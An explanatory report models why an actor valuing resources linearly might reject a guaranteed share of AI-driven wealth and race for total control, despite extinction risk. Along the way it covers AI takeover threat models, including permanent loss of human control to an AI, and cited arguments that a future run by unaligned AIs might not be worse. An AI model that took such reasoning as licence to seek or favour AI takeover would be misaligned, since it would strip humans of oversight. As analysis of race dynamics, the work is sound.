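# Why an actor with linear returns to resources might risk catastrophe for total control of advanced AI

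## What is the choice, and what does it mean to value resources linearly?

In an AI race, states or companies each try to build a powerful system before the others, and haste can make them less careful about safety. One remedy is a deal in which everyone slows down and gets a share of what the technology later brings. Advanced AI could create so much wealth that even a small share would make any party richer than anyone alive today, so the deal is easy to accept for an actor that gains little from further wealth once it has plenty. It may be harder to accept for a *linear-value actor*, a person, group, state or AI for which twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much, at every scale. Such an actor may turn down a guaranteed minority share and race for the whole, even at a large risk of human extinction.

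Suppose that a state's rivals offer it one tenth of all the resources that civilisation will ever reach, and that the state can trust the offer completely. If it refuses, a race follows. The race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses control to an AI that serves no human party. If no catastrophe happens, the state has an even chance of winning, in which case it decides alone what becomes of everything. Otherwise a rival decides, and the state gets nothing. Refusing therefore gives a 30% chance of everything, a 30% chance of nothing and a 40% chance of catastrophe. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

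Most people would readily take the tenth. The two options are usually compared by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Counted purely in resources, the race has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 of the total, three times the deal's 0.1.

Few people are persuaded by that average, and economists have a standard explanation. An actor cares about how good an amount of resources is for it, which may not be proportional to the amount itself. A *utility function* assigns a number to each amount, showing how much the actor values having it. The actor compares gambles by their expected utility, so the result depends on the shape of the function.

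### Linear, concave, satiable and convex values

With *linear* values, every added unit of resources is worth the same as the last, so a billionth galaxy adds as much as the first. With *concave* values, each added unit is worth less than the one before. If value grows with the square root of resources, for instance, an actor needs four times as much to be twice as well off. *Satiable* values are an extreme case, in which resources beyond some amount add almost nothing, as for someone who wants only one comfortable planet. With *convex* values, each added unit is worth more than the last. If value grows with the square of resources, doubling them makes the actor four times as well off.

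The table applies one simple function of each kind to the offer of a guaranteed tenth, with nothing valued at 0 and everything at 1.

| Values | Illustrative utility function | Value of a sure tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | The square of the share | 0.01 |
| Linear | The share itself | 0.10 |
| Concave | The square root of the share | 0.32 |
| Satiable | Rises up to a millionth of the total, then stays flat | 1.00 |

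On this scale, the right-hand column also gives the lowest chance of winning everything at which the actor would give up its tenth. The race in the example offers a 30% chance, which is more than enough for the linear and convex actors, far too low for the satiable one, and slightly too low for the actor with square-root values. If the risk of catastrophe fell from 40% to 30%, the chance of winning everything would rise to 35%, and the square-root actor would race as well. Concave values therefore raise the chance of winning an actor needs before it will race, by an amount that depends on how quickly its gains fall off, but they do not guarantee caution.

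*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives two examples that suggest ordinary human values are concave, and in many respects satiable. The first is that most people would much rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so a linear-value actor would be indifferent. The second is that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, whether the poor get 5% or nothing matters far more than whether they get 5% or 10%.

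The difference between concave and satiable values matters more as the resources at stake grow. Square-root values are concave but have no ceiling, so an actor that holds them always wants more, though less and less keenly. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, similarly distinguishes bounded ethical views, which limit how good a future can be, from unbounded ones. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum version of one of those essays, value on an unbounded view may grow in proportion to resources, faster, or more slowly. Its example of an unbounded view is risk-neutral total utilitarianism, on which enough happy people could produce any quantity of value.

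A linear-value actor is risk-neutral, so even if it bets the species on a coin toss, it gets nothing from the gamble itself. It is indifferent between 30% of all resources for certain and a 30% chance of everything, and it would take 31% for certain over that gamble. The convex actor in the table does seek risk. It would swap its certain tenth for a 2% chance of everything, although the gamble brings only a fifth as much on average. A linear-value actor would refuse that swap. It races in the opening example because the deal offers it less than racing does on average, and it would accept a good enough deal.

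Risk neutrality requires another assumption besides linearity. An actor could believe that twice the resources make an outcome exactly twice as good and still prefer a certain good outcome to a gamble with a somewhat higher average value. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a choice between 2,000 extra years of life for certain and a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, with every year equally good. The gamble is worth 3,000 years on average, but Bostrom thinks most people would decline it. A linear-value actor in the full sense would accept, because it ranks gambles by their expected value alone.

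### Why one actor might end up with everything

The choice between a tenth of the world and all of it arises only if advanced AI makes *total control* possible, meaning that one actor gains a lasting lead and then decides alone how all reachable resources are used. Nobody has this choice in ordinary politics, because great powers have nuclear weapons, economies depend on one another, and a country that falls behind in one technology can usually get by with older ones.

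The main argument that AI might upset the balance between leading militaries is that it could greatly speed up research. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) considered an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and design ever better successors. A state might gain sole access to such systems for a few months or years and use them to speed up research of every kind. A rival only months behind could then be many generations of technology behind. A lead of many generations might let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, though a lead of one generation probably would not. Shulman and Armstrong did not expect AI-guided weapons to upset the balance, since a state that lags slightly in drones can still deter an attack with its existing nuclear weapons.

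The value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up technological progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the old rate, which seems useful but hardly decisive against a nuclear power. A four-year lead amounts to forty years, which might be decisive. The United States had a nuclear lead of four years, from its first test in 1945 to the first Soviet test in 1949, but did not turn that monopoly into lasting dominance. Shulman and Armstrong argue that the leader in an intelligence explosion could secure a monopoly with far less money and far fewer deaths than the United States would have needed.

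The same history shows how a lead can shrink. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union catch up, and Britain's 1952 test drew on its formal part in the project. As Shulman and Armstrong recognise, a runaway lead depends on how fast the leading project improves compared with how fast its technology spreads to others. How those rates will compare for AI is an empirical question, and nuclear history is not enough to answer it.

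To have total control, the leader must also stay ahead. Bostrom and colleagues point to automated security and surveillance, which could let a regime survive without support from the wider elite or the public. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and a regime with capable enough machines would need far fewer of them. Bostrom calls the end state a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could in principle be a democratic world government, but total control means that one party to the race holds that position and answers to nobody else.

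People who study security have not settled any of this. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether artificial general intelligence would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or would mainly put destructive power into more hands. If the second view is right, total control would be hard to win and harder to keep, and an actor racing for it would be overestimating what it could gain. But the actor need not be certain of getting total control, because even a modest chance is enough to make the choice a real one, provided that the deal it is offered is small.

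### The size of the prize

"All reachable resources" means far more than the Earth. Bostrom and colleagues expect that, within some years of strongly superintelligent AI, a civilisation could build spacecraft that travel between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light and copy themselves using the material at each destination. They estimate that between 10^18 and 10^20 stars are reachable if no other civilisation stands in the way. These could support something like 10^35 human lives over the remaining life of the universe, or 10^58 and more if the minds are digital. Most of this would take an immense time to realise, so it can sway only an actor that cares about the very distant future. They add that such patience may become more common if people come to expect vastly longer lives.

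At the low figure, a tenth of 10^18 stars is 10^17, which is more than twelve million stars for every person now living. That is enough for any use an actor with satiable values has for resources, so it has no reason to bargain for more. An actor that values resources linearly still wants the other nine tenths, because each of those stars is worth exactly as much to it as each one it has.

The astronomical figures have little effect on the linear-value actor's choice. If other civilisations occupy most of the sky and the number of available stars is a thousand times smaller, the deal and the prize for winning both shrink a thousandfold, so the comparison is still 0.1 against 0.3. But a larger prize makes the two kinds of actor behave more differently. In a small world, a satiable actor might have to fight to get enough. In a universe of 10^18 stars, it can accept a tiny share, while the linear-value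 actor still wants as large a fraction as it would in a small world.

### Where the question came from

The subject grew out of a debate about regulation. Some writers wanted governments to slow the development of machines as capable as skilled humans. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman addressed this dispute in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), which describes how such software differs from nuclear weapons. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong outlined a mathematical model of a risky AI race, in which the danger depends partly on how strongly each competitor prefers to be the first to develop safe AI.

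In discussing collaboration in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tied that preference to the shape of an actor's values. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it holds more than one galaxy for each living person. Bostrom judged that most people would choose one galaxy for certain over a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, and concluded that self-interest should generally favour deals that guarantee everyone a share, however small. He limited this conclusion to satiable preferences, whereas some prominent ethical theories value resources linearly. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of those pages, raises a further worry. People's returns to resources diminish today, which makes compromise easier, but they may diminish less in future, for example if wealth can buy more time to live instead of entertainments that nobody has time for.

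### Four quantities

Three quantities describe the choice in general terms. The *guaranteed share*, g, is the fraction of future resources the actor is sure to receive if it accepts the deal. The *catastrophe risk*, r, is the probability of catastrophe if the actors race. The *winning chance*, p, is the probability that the actor gains total control if it races and no catastrophe happens. In the opening example, g is 0.1, r is 0.4 and p is 0.5, so the overall chance of total control is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

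The last quantity, v, is the value the actor places on a future in which a rival controls everything, on a scale where its own total control is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0. *AI arms race*, an online discussion of a race model with the same scale, uses the example of superweapons. The winner rules the world, the losers live as second-class citizens in a peaceful empire, and everyone dies if the weapon goes off. In this example, how far v lies above 0 depends on how much better the actor thinks it is to live in the empire than to die.

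An actor's v also depends on how bad it thinks extinction is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium, with winning safely worth 1 and a separate penalty, C, for catastrophe. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0 and C is 9, extinction is worth −9. When these values are rescaled so that extinction is 0 and winning safely is 1, the rival's victory is worth 0.9, so v is high even though the actor gets nothing under its rival's rule. The state in the opening example has a v of 0, meaning that it regards a future in its rival's hands as no better than human extinction.

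## How much risk of extinction would such an actor accept?

The actor's *acceptance threshold* is the highest catastrophe risk at which it still prefers racing to the deal. The four quantities are enough to calculate it. The formulas and percentages below are this report's own illustrations and use invented inputs, except where a named work supplies a figure. They show what raises or lowers the threshold but do not estimate it for any real actor. At first, they assume that the deal itself carries no risk.

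### When a rival's victory is worth nothing

For the state in the opening example, v is 0. The deal gives it g for certain. The race gives it everything, but only if the world avoids catastrophe, which has probability 1 − r, and the state then wins, which has probability p. Every other outcome is worth 0, so the race as a whole is worth (1 − r)p. A linear-value actor races when

(1 − r)p > g.

Dividing both sides by p gives 1 − r > g/p, so r must be below the threshold of 1 − g/p.

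With a guaranteed share of 10% and a 50% chance of winning, g/p is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%. The state would still race if the risk were almost double the 40% in the example. At exactly 80%, racing gives it a 10% chance of getting everything (0.2 × 0.5), which it values the same as a guaranteed 10% share.

For other kinds of values, the formula uses the value of a sure g instead of g. For an actor with square-root values, a sure tenth is worth 0.32, so its threshold is 1 − 0.32/0.5, or about 37%. An actor whose values are satiated at a tenth already gets all it wants from the deal. It would refuse even a perfectly safe race, so its threshold is zero. The table gives thresholds for other offers and odds.

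| Values | g = 10%, p = 50% | g = 10%, p = 20% | g = 25%, p = 50% | g = 50%, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (square of the share) | 98% | 95% | 88% | 50% |
| Linear | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Concave (square root of the share) | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Satiated at a tenth | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the ratio of g to p matters for a linear-value actor, so the two middle columns agree. An actor with a one-in-five chance is as tempted to refuse an offer of 10% as an actor with an even chance is to refuse an offer of 25%.

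The last column shows that linear values don't always make an actor reckless. If a linear actor has an even chance of winning and the deal guarantees it half, it gets half of everything on average either way, so any added risk of catastrophe makes racing worse. Only the convex actor still races. A linear actor is tempted to race only when its guaranteed share is smaller than its chance of winning.

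Real offers may often be close to that chance. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests that the terms of a compromise depend on how likely each side would be to win if they fought for everything, and that these probabilities may roughly follow the sides' resources. A linear-value actor that judged its chances correctly would accept such terms, though the two sides might not agree on them. If an actor with an even chance believes it has a 70% chance, it will reject an offer of half and accept a risk of up to 29% to try for everything.

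Strongly concave values leave much more room for a deal. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), two great powers have equal chances of ending up with 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets one unit. Both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would then value a guaranteed 100 units, or 1% of the total, as much as the gamble. A power with linear values would need a guarantee of about 5,000. The concave powers would therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 1% to the race, even though the model includes no risk of catastrophe.

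The table has a close parallel in economics. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility, the same kind of values as in Forethought's example, the society runs the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold at a total extinction risk of 33%. With a more sharply curved utility function, it stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a still more curved one, the total risk falls to 2%. Under these last two functions, even infinite consumption would add only limited value. When Jones doubled the annual risk to 2%, all three societies declined to use the AI.

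Jones's logarithmic society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, while Forethought's logarithmic powers would turn down even a safe race if guaranteed a share of a few per cent. Most of the difference arises because Jones's society would be risking present living standards, whereas Forethought's powers would be giving up a share of a vastly larger future. Concave values make an actor cautious mainly when it already has something good to lose, so they do more to prevent a race if there is a credible deal to accept. A LessWrong post, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, equates Jones's cutoff with what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter".

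### When a rival's victory is worth something

Setting v at 0 keeps the arithmetic simple. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this assumption in its model but describes it as probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs.

We can define v precisely using gambles. *No easy eutopia*, a forum post about how good the future could be, counts the best future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. Similarly, an actor's v is 0.3 if it is indifferent between certain rule by its rival and a gamble with a 30% chance of its own total control and a 70% chance of extinction. If it prefers its rival's rule to a gamble with a 90% chance of control and a 10% chance of extinction, its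 v is above 0.9.

A positive v adds something to both options. Under the deal, the rival controls the remaining 1 − g of all resources, which the actor values at (1 − g)v. In the race, the rival wins with probability 1 − p if there is no catastrophe. The actor therefore compares

(1 − r)[p + (1 − p)v] with g + (1 − g)v.

Suppose v is 0.3 and the other numbers are as before. The deal is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and a race without catastrophe is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The actor needs at least a 0.37/0.65, or 57%, chance of survival to race, so the highest risk of catastrophe it would accept falls from 80% to about 43%. It would still narrowly prefer to race at the 40% risk in the opening example.

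| Value of a rival's control (v) | Value of the deal | Value of a race without catastrophe | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 4% |

The threshold falls because the rival holds nine tenths of the future for certain under the deal, but wins only sometimes in the race. A little algebra turns the comparison into a single formula for the threshold:

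(p − g)(1 − v) / [p + (1 − p)v].

If 0 ≤ v < 1, this is positive exactly when p > g. An actor who thinks better of its rival is therefore less tempted to take the risk, but the temptation disappears only when the actor no longer cares which of them wins.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts the opposite effect in some cases. It argues that if defeat is less bad than catastrophe, racing has a higher expected value, so states may be somewhat more tempted to break an agreement, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low. That follows if the value of cooperation doesn't depend on the actor's opinion of its rival, for instance because both sides remain independent and neither rules the other. In a division of all future resources, that opinion affects the value of the deal even more than the value of racing. A better opinion of the rival makes this kind of deal easier to accept,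 but it may not make an agreement that only preserves the status quo any more attractive.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests what might determine v. Its "winner's advantage" variable runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all. For its "moderate enemies" the advantage is 0.7, so the loser gets 0.3. If catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing, v is 0.3, but the model's separate penalty for catastrophe can push v higher. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 15%. For an actor with an even chance of winning and an offer of a tenth, the threshold falls to 15% when v is about 0.68. If the winner takes all, a v of 0.68 means the actor regards catastrophe as a little more than twice as bad as winning is good.

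An actor that cares only about the resources it controls has no reason to consider extinction worse than a rival's total victory, because both leave it with nothing. To consider extinction worse, it must also care about something else, such as the lives of its citizens or the survival of the species. An actor with purely linear values is therefore more dangerous than one that also has a strong aversion to killing everyone, even if both want galaxies equally.

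A negative v means that the actor would rather humanity end than its rival control everything. It may still accept a deal, because its own share can make up for what the rival does with the rest. The deal is worth g + (1 − g)v, which falls below zero when v is less than −g/(1 − g). For an offer of a tenth, that threshold is about −0.11, and an actor with a lower v prefers catastrophe to the deal and will race at any risk. For an offer of half, the threshold is −1, so a larger share can sustain a deal between parties who detest each other. At even odds of winning, an actor with a v below −1 would also prefer catastrophe to a safe race, and would want the race to be more dangerous.

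The parties could also lower the threshold without transferring resources. If the rival credibly agrees not to do the things the actor most objects to, v rises. A commenter in the online discussion of *p utopia is more important than p doom* makes a similar point about the values developers give AI systems. The commenter argues that people with different values can often both get most of what they want, so a utilitarian might value an AI with partly utilitarian values half as much as one with fully utilitarian values. Efforts to build AI that serves several sets of values would then make losing a race much less bad. In the example here, raising v from 0 to 0.5 cuts the threshold from 80% to 27%.

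### When the deal is risky too

Catastrophe is still possible under a deal, because the parties may make a mistake while building the technology together, or some other disaster may strike while they wait. If the probability of catastrophe under the deal is c, the deal's value is multiplied by 1 − c. With v at 0, the actor races when (1 − r)p > (1 − c)g, so the threshold for r becomes 1 − (1 − c)g/p.

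In the main example, a 10% risk under the deal raises the threshold only from 80% to 82%, or from 43% to 49% if v is 0.3. When g and p are both 50%, the threshold equals c, so the actor accepts no more risk than the deal already carries.

The actor is really comparing two chances of survival. With an offer of a tenth, even odds and a v of 0, it races unless doing so cuts the chance of survival to less than a fifth of what it would be under the deal. With a v of 0.3, the cutoff is 57%. (Deploying a system now rather than waiting can involve the same comparison, although waiting has costs of its own.)

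*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that a pause carries no risk, so its model counts the full 15% risk from racing as added risk. The 15% figure draws on expert surveys. Among more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the probability of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more. They were estimating the risk from advanced AI in general, some of which would probably remain after a deal. If so, a race with a total risk of 15% would add less risk than the model assumes, and racing would look better to every actor in the table.

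*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is generally in nobody's self-interest, including the likely winner's, because it substantially raises several risks and gives up the benefits of cooperation. The thresholds suggest that whether this argument would persuade a linear-value actor depends on how its share compares with its chance of winning. If the two are close, any substantial increase in risk is enough to make racing the worse choice. If the share is a fifth of its chance of winning and v is 0, the actor would still prefer to race even if doing so raised the risk from 5% to 50%. The argument is therefore strongest against an actor that has been offered a good deal or would lose something besides resources in a catastrophe.

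### Is catastrophe worth nothing?

The value of 0 used so far for catastrophe fits a disaster that leaves the universe empty. But catastrophe also includes losing control to an AI, which might settle the galaxies itself. Some utilitarians think its civilisation could be very valuable.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from total utilitarianism that a future run by unaligned AIs is not clearly worse in expectation than the alternatives. Total utilitarianism counts the welfare of every being equally, so whether future minds share human preferences does not matter in itself, provided that they have good lives. The post argues that sophisticated AIs may well be conscious, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, and most theories tie it to how a mind processes information rather than what the mind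 is made of. AIs that learn from human data may also pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Few humans are total utilitarians, so human control would not guarantee a future that utilitarians regard as good.

It also quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees. He thinks people are sympathetic to such AIs because they picture them as humanity's children, when corporations would be just as accurate a comparison. For example, an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising its own odd version of profit.

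Even if the AIs were conscious, a large gap in value could remain. Someone who tries to create good lives will probably create far more of them per star than an AI that produces some happiness as a by-product of other work. A utilitarian linear-value actor wants the most value from every star, so it would not consider the two futures equal just because both contain some happy minds. The more specific the actor's view of how resources should be used, the less likely an AI is to use them that way by accident.

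To include this in the calculation, let a be the value of what follows a catastrophe, on a scale where zero is a universe with nothing of value in it. When v is 0, the race is worth (1 − r)p + ra, and the threshold is (p − g)/(p − a). In the main example, raising a from 0 to 0.05 raises the threshold from 80% to 89%. If a is 0.1, the AI's future is worth as much as the deal, so the actor will race at any level of risk. If v is 0.3, the deal is worth more, and raising a from 0 to 0.1 raises the threshold only from 43% to 51%.

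If the AI would fill the universe with suffering, a is negative, which lowers the threshold. With a at −0.5 and v at 0, it falls to 40%. An actor that is very unsure about a should use the probability-weighted average of a across all catastrophes, including those that leave nothing behind.

An actor may also prefer rule by an AI to rule by its human rival. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* considers this plausible, partly because current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people, and future systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human. It acknowledges that training AI systems more heavily for economic output could make them less nice. One commenter on the piece argues that an AI that seizes power probably has much worse values than the average AI, just as a person who seizes power is probably worse than the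 average person. People know far less about what AIs will value, so the bad cases could be much further from the average for AIs than for humans.

When deciding whether to race, though, the actor has to compare the AI's future with the deal as well as with defeat. An actor that values a rival's control at 0 and an AI's at 0.05 would rather lose to the AI than to the rival, but would still prefer a guaranteed tenth to either. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. The calculation partly supports that warning, since an actor that expects a good AI civilisation after its own failure has less to fear from failing. It also shows that such an actor would have to expect a lot from AIs that nobody had managed to align before it turned down a good deal for that reason.

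### Repeated bets and certain ruin

The best-known objection to choosing this way is that it leads to ruin. In a 2022 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted, with some caveats. When Cowen suggested that the game would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

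Each round looks like a good bet because it multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02 (0.51 × 2). After ten rounds, the expected number is 1.22. But that average comes entirely from the roughly 1 in 840 chance (0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%) of ending with 1,024 Earths. In every other case, none survive. A player who never stops is practically certain to destroy everything.

The remark later came up in court. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reposted a report that the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud had described him as willing to flip a coin over whether life on Earth continued.

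Cowen's question alluded to a much older puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it comes up heads and receives $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values money linearly and without limit. Each possible flip adds one dollar to the expected payout, because the prize doubles as its probability halves. A game capped at n flips is therefore worth n dollars to Lin, and the full game is worth more to her than any finite amount, although its actual payout is always finite.

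Russell and Isaacs show that this makes Lin waste money. She has a ticket for one St. Petersburg game, and a stranger offers to swap it for an equivalent ticket plus $100. She pays $50 to travel to the meeting. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own unplayed ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid, so she was certain to waste the fare.

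Both puzzles need prizes that can grow without limit, but a bid for total control can win no more than all the resources within reach. If the St. Petersburg game pays in stars and there are 10^20 of them, the high estimate of the number within reach, the prizes run out after 66 doublings and the game is worth only 66 stars. Bankman-Fried's main caveat concerned the same limit. He assumed that the two Earths were in separate universes, because people from the first might otherwise have settled the second anyway.

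The ceiling also limits how much risk a linear-value actor will accept over a series of gambles. Suppose the actor starts with a guaranteed tenth of all resources and plays Cowen's game with that share. After three wins, it has eight tenths and cannot double its share again. It has a 13% chance of getting that far, so the plan is worth about 0.106 on average, slightly more than the tenth it started with. The actor would therefore accept an 87% chance of ruin. But if v is 0, it would reject any plan that left it less than a 10% chance of ending with any resources, however many gambles the plan contained.

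In Jones's model, a society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. If utility were linear in consumption, with death worth 0, each additional year would raise expected value by about 9%. With no limit on consumption, the society would never stop running the AI, and extinction would become practically certain. If the AI could multiply consumption by at most ten billion, the society would run it for about 230 years, at a total extinction risk of 90%.

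Another reply to the ruin objection is that the actor bids for total control only once. Either success or catastrophe would rule out further bids, so the losses of repeated gambling never build up. But this removes a common reason for choosing by average outcomes, which is that good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many bets. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay that defends maximising expected utility, argues that a single gamble with a high chance of failure can still be reasonable. It compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. Someone who would give up one certain life for a coin flip that might save five, and five certain lives for a coin flip that might save fifteen, should also give up one certain life for a one-in-four chance of saving fifteen. Repeating this reasoning with more coin flips supports taking the 1% chance of saving a thousand.

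The essay's most persuasive argument for that gamble is also an argument against a race. If a thousand people are drowning, saving one at random gives each a 0.1% chance of survival, while the gamble gives each a 1% chance, so all of them would want the gamble. In the opening example, everyone lives under a safe deal, while the race exposes everyone to a 40% chance of catastrophe. Anyone who mainly wants to survive would choose the deal. The linear-value actor can still prefer the race, but only because it wants the other nine tenths of the universe, and it cannot claim to be taking the risk on behalf of the people who would bear it.

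The essay also accepts that unlimited utility leads to *fanaticism*, in which a large enough prize outweighs any certain good, however small the chance of winning it. This is one reason its author is interested in utility functions with an upper limit. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin asks whether the mistake lies in linear utility or in formal decision-making itself, and does not want to give up taking calculated risks altogether.

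A linear-value actor avoids fanaticism only if there is a limit to the resources it could gain. If physics allowed the winner to create new universes, for example, total control would start another series of bets. The actor would take every bet that was favourable on average, even if it risked the whole existing future, and the ruin objection would fully apply.

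## Who values resources this way?

Few people seem to want resources for themselves in this way. Most would rather have certain power over their own life than a one-in-ten chance of power over ten lives. Bostrom and colleagues take this as a sign that returns to power diminish quickly, and they think returns to wealth do too. If they are right, most people who don't know who will build superintelligence first should welcome a kind of insurance in which the winner shares some of the gains with everyone else.

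The example is persuasive partly because one of the lives is the person's own. Losing power over it would be a disaster, while most people have little use for power over nine strangers. The choice therefore shows how much people care about having enough, but not how someone who already had enough would choose between a thousand galaxies for certain and a one-in-ten chance of ten thousand.

*All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an online essay, gives a general reason to expect concave values: an agent does the best thing available first, which leaves only less good things to do next. It also estimates that people spend about ten times as much on welfare, which spreads wealth out, as on lottery tickets, which concentrate it. But it suggests that a person's values may become linear at the extreme, because once people have improved their own surroundings as far as they can, they act mainly on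 what they want for the rest of the world.

### Personal wants and moral aims in one person

Suppose a millionth of all resources would satisfy a leader's personal wants, and the leader also has a moral aim that every additional star serves equally well. As in the opening example, a deal guarantees the leader a tenth of all resources, and a race offers an even chance of winning. If personal wants carry 30% of the weight and the moral aim 70%, the deal is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

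The value of racing depends on what happens to the loser. If the leader would still live comfortably under a victorious rival, a race without catastrophe is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the leader will accept a catastrophe risk of up to 43%. If the rival would kill the leader, the race is worth only 0.5, and the threshold falls to 26%. The table gives thresholds for other weights, which are also invented, and assumes the leader sees no moral value in a rival's control.

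| Weight on personal wants | Threshold if losers live comfortably | Threshold if losers die |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 65% | 62% |
| 30% | 43% | 26% |
| 50% | 27% | 0% |
| 90% | 4% | 0% |

A leader who cares equally about a good life and a moral aim would accept a 27% risk of extinction if they would still live comfortably after losing. The same leader would refuse even a safe race if they feared that losing would ruin them personally.

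A person who values resources linearly could look ordinary today. Hardly any present choice changes how much of the universe serves a moral aim, so how people insure their houses or choose their jobs reveals only their personal wants. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* raises the possibility that people have radically different values and hide them, because sharing a world requires a common plan and those who carry it out distrust dissenters.

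Charity is a partial exception. A donor with $1,000 for a problem that could absorb billions faces almost no diminishing returns, and may sensibly prefer a 10% chance of saving twenty lives to saving one for certain. But this risk neutrality need not extend to galaxies' worth of resources, because most charitable causes would be fully funded with far less. Once a disease is eradicated, for example, fighting it takes no more money.

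### Aims that do not run out

Total utilitarianism is the clearest example of a moral aim with no natural limit, because it counts happy lives around a second star as much as those around the first. Few people have stated such values as openly as Bankman-Fried did when he accepted Cowen's bet on a second Earth.

People with other aims can also value resources linearly. AI Frontiers describes accelerationists, a group of technologists who want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use. Someone who wants a religion, a nation or a way of life to fill as many worlds as possible could also value each world equally.

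Grand language about space is weak evidence of linear values, though. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one, and Torres, a critic of such ideas, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. Musk did not say whether reaching two galaxies would be twice as good as reaching one, as linear values would imply.

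*Superintelligence 28* mentions that resources might buy extra years of life, which could make even personal wants harder to satisfy. If each extra year cost the same and were as good as the last, a selfish person's returns to resources would stop diminishing. That would remove one cause of concave values without making the person risk-neutral. They might still refuse to gamble with those years, as Bostrom thinks most people would.

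### Who ends up in charge

Linear values may be more common among people who lead AI projects than in the general population, because these leaders have usually taken risks that others declined. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 talented people are risk-neutral, and that all 50 stake their careers on a long shot, along with one in twenty of the others. About 98 people then take the gamble. If luck alone decides who succeeds, about half of the successful people will be risk-neutral, compared with 5% of the original group.

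Repeated gambling works against this effect. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* points out that convex agents will almost always lose everything, because they keep betting everything they have. A linear-value actor that took every favourable all-or-nothing bet would usually lose everything too. Many of those who remain at the top may have gambled once and then become careful.

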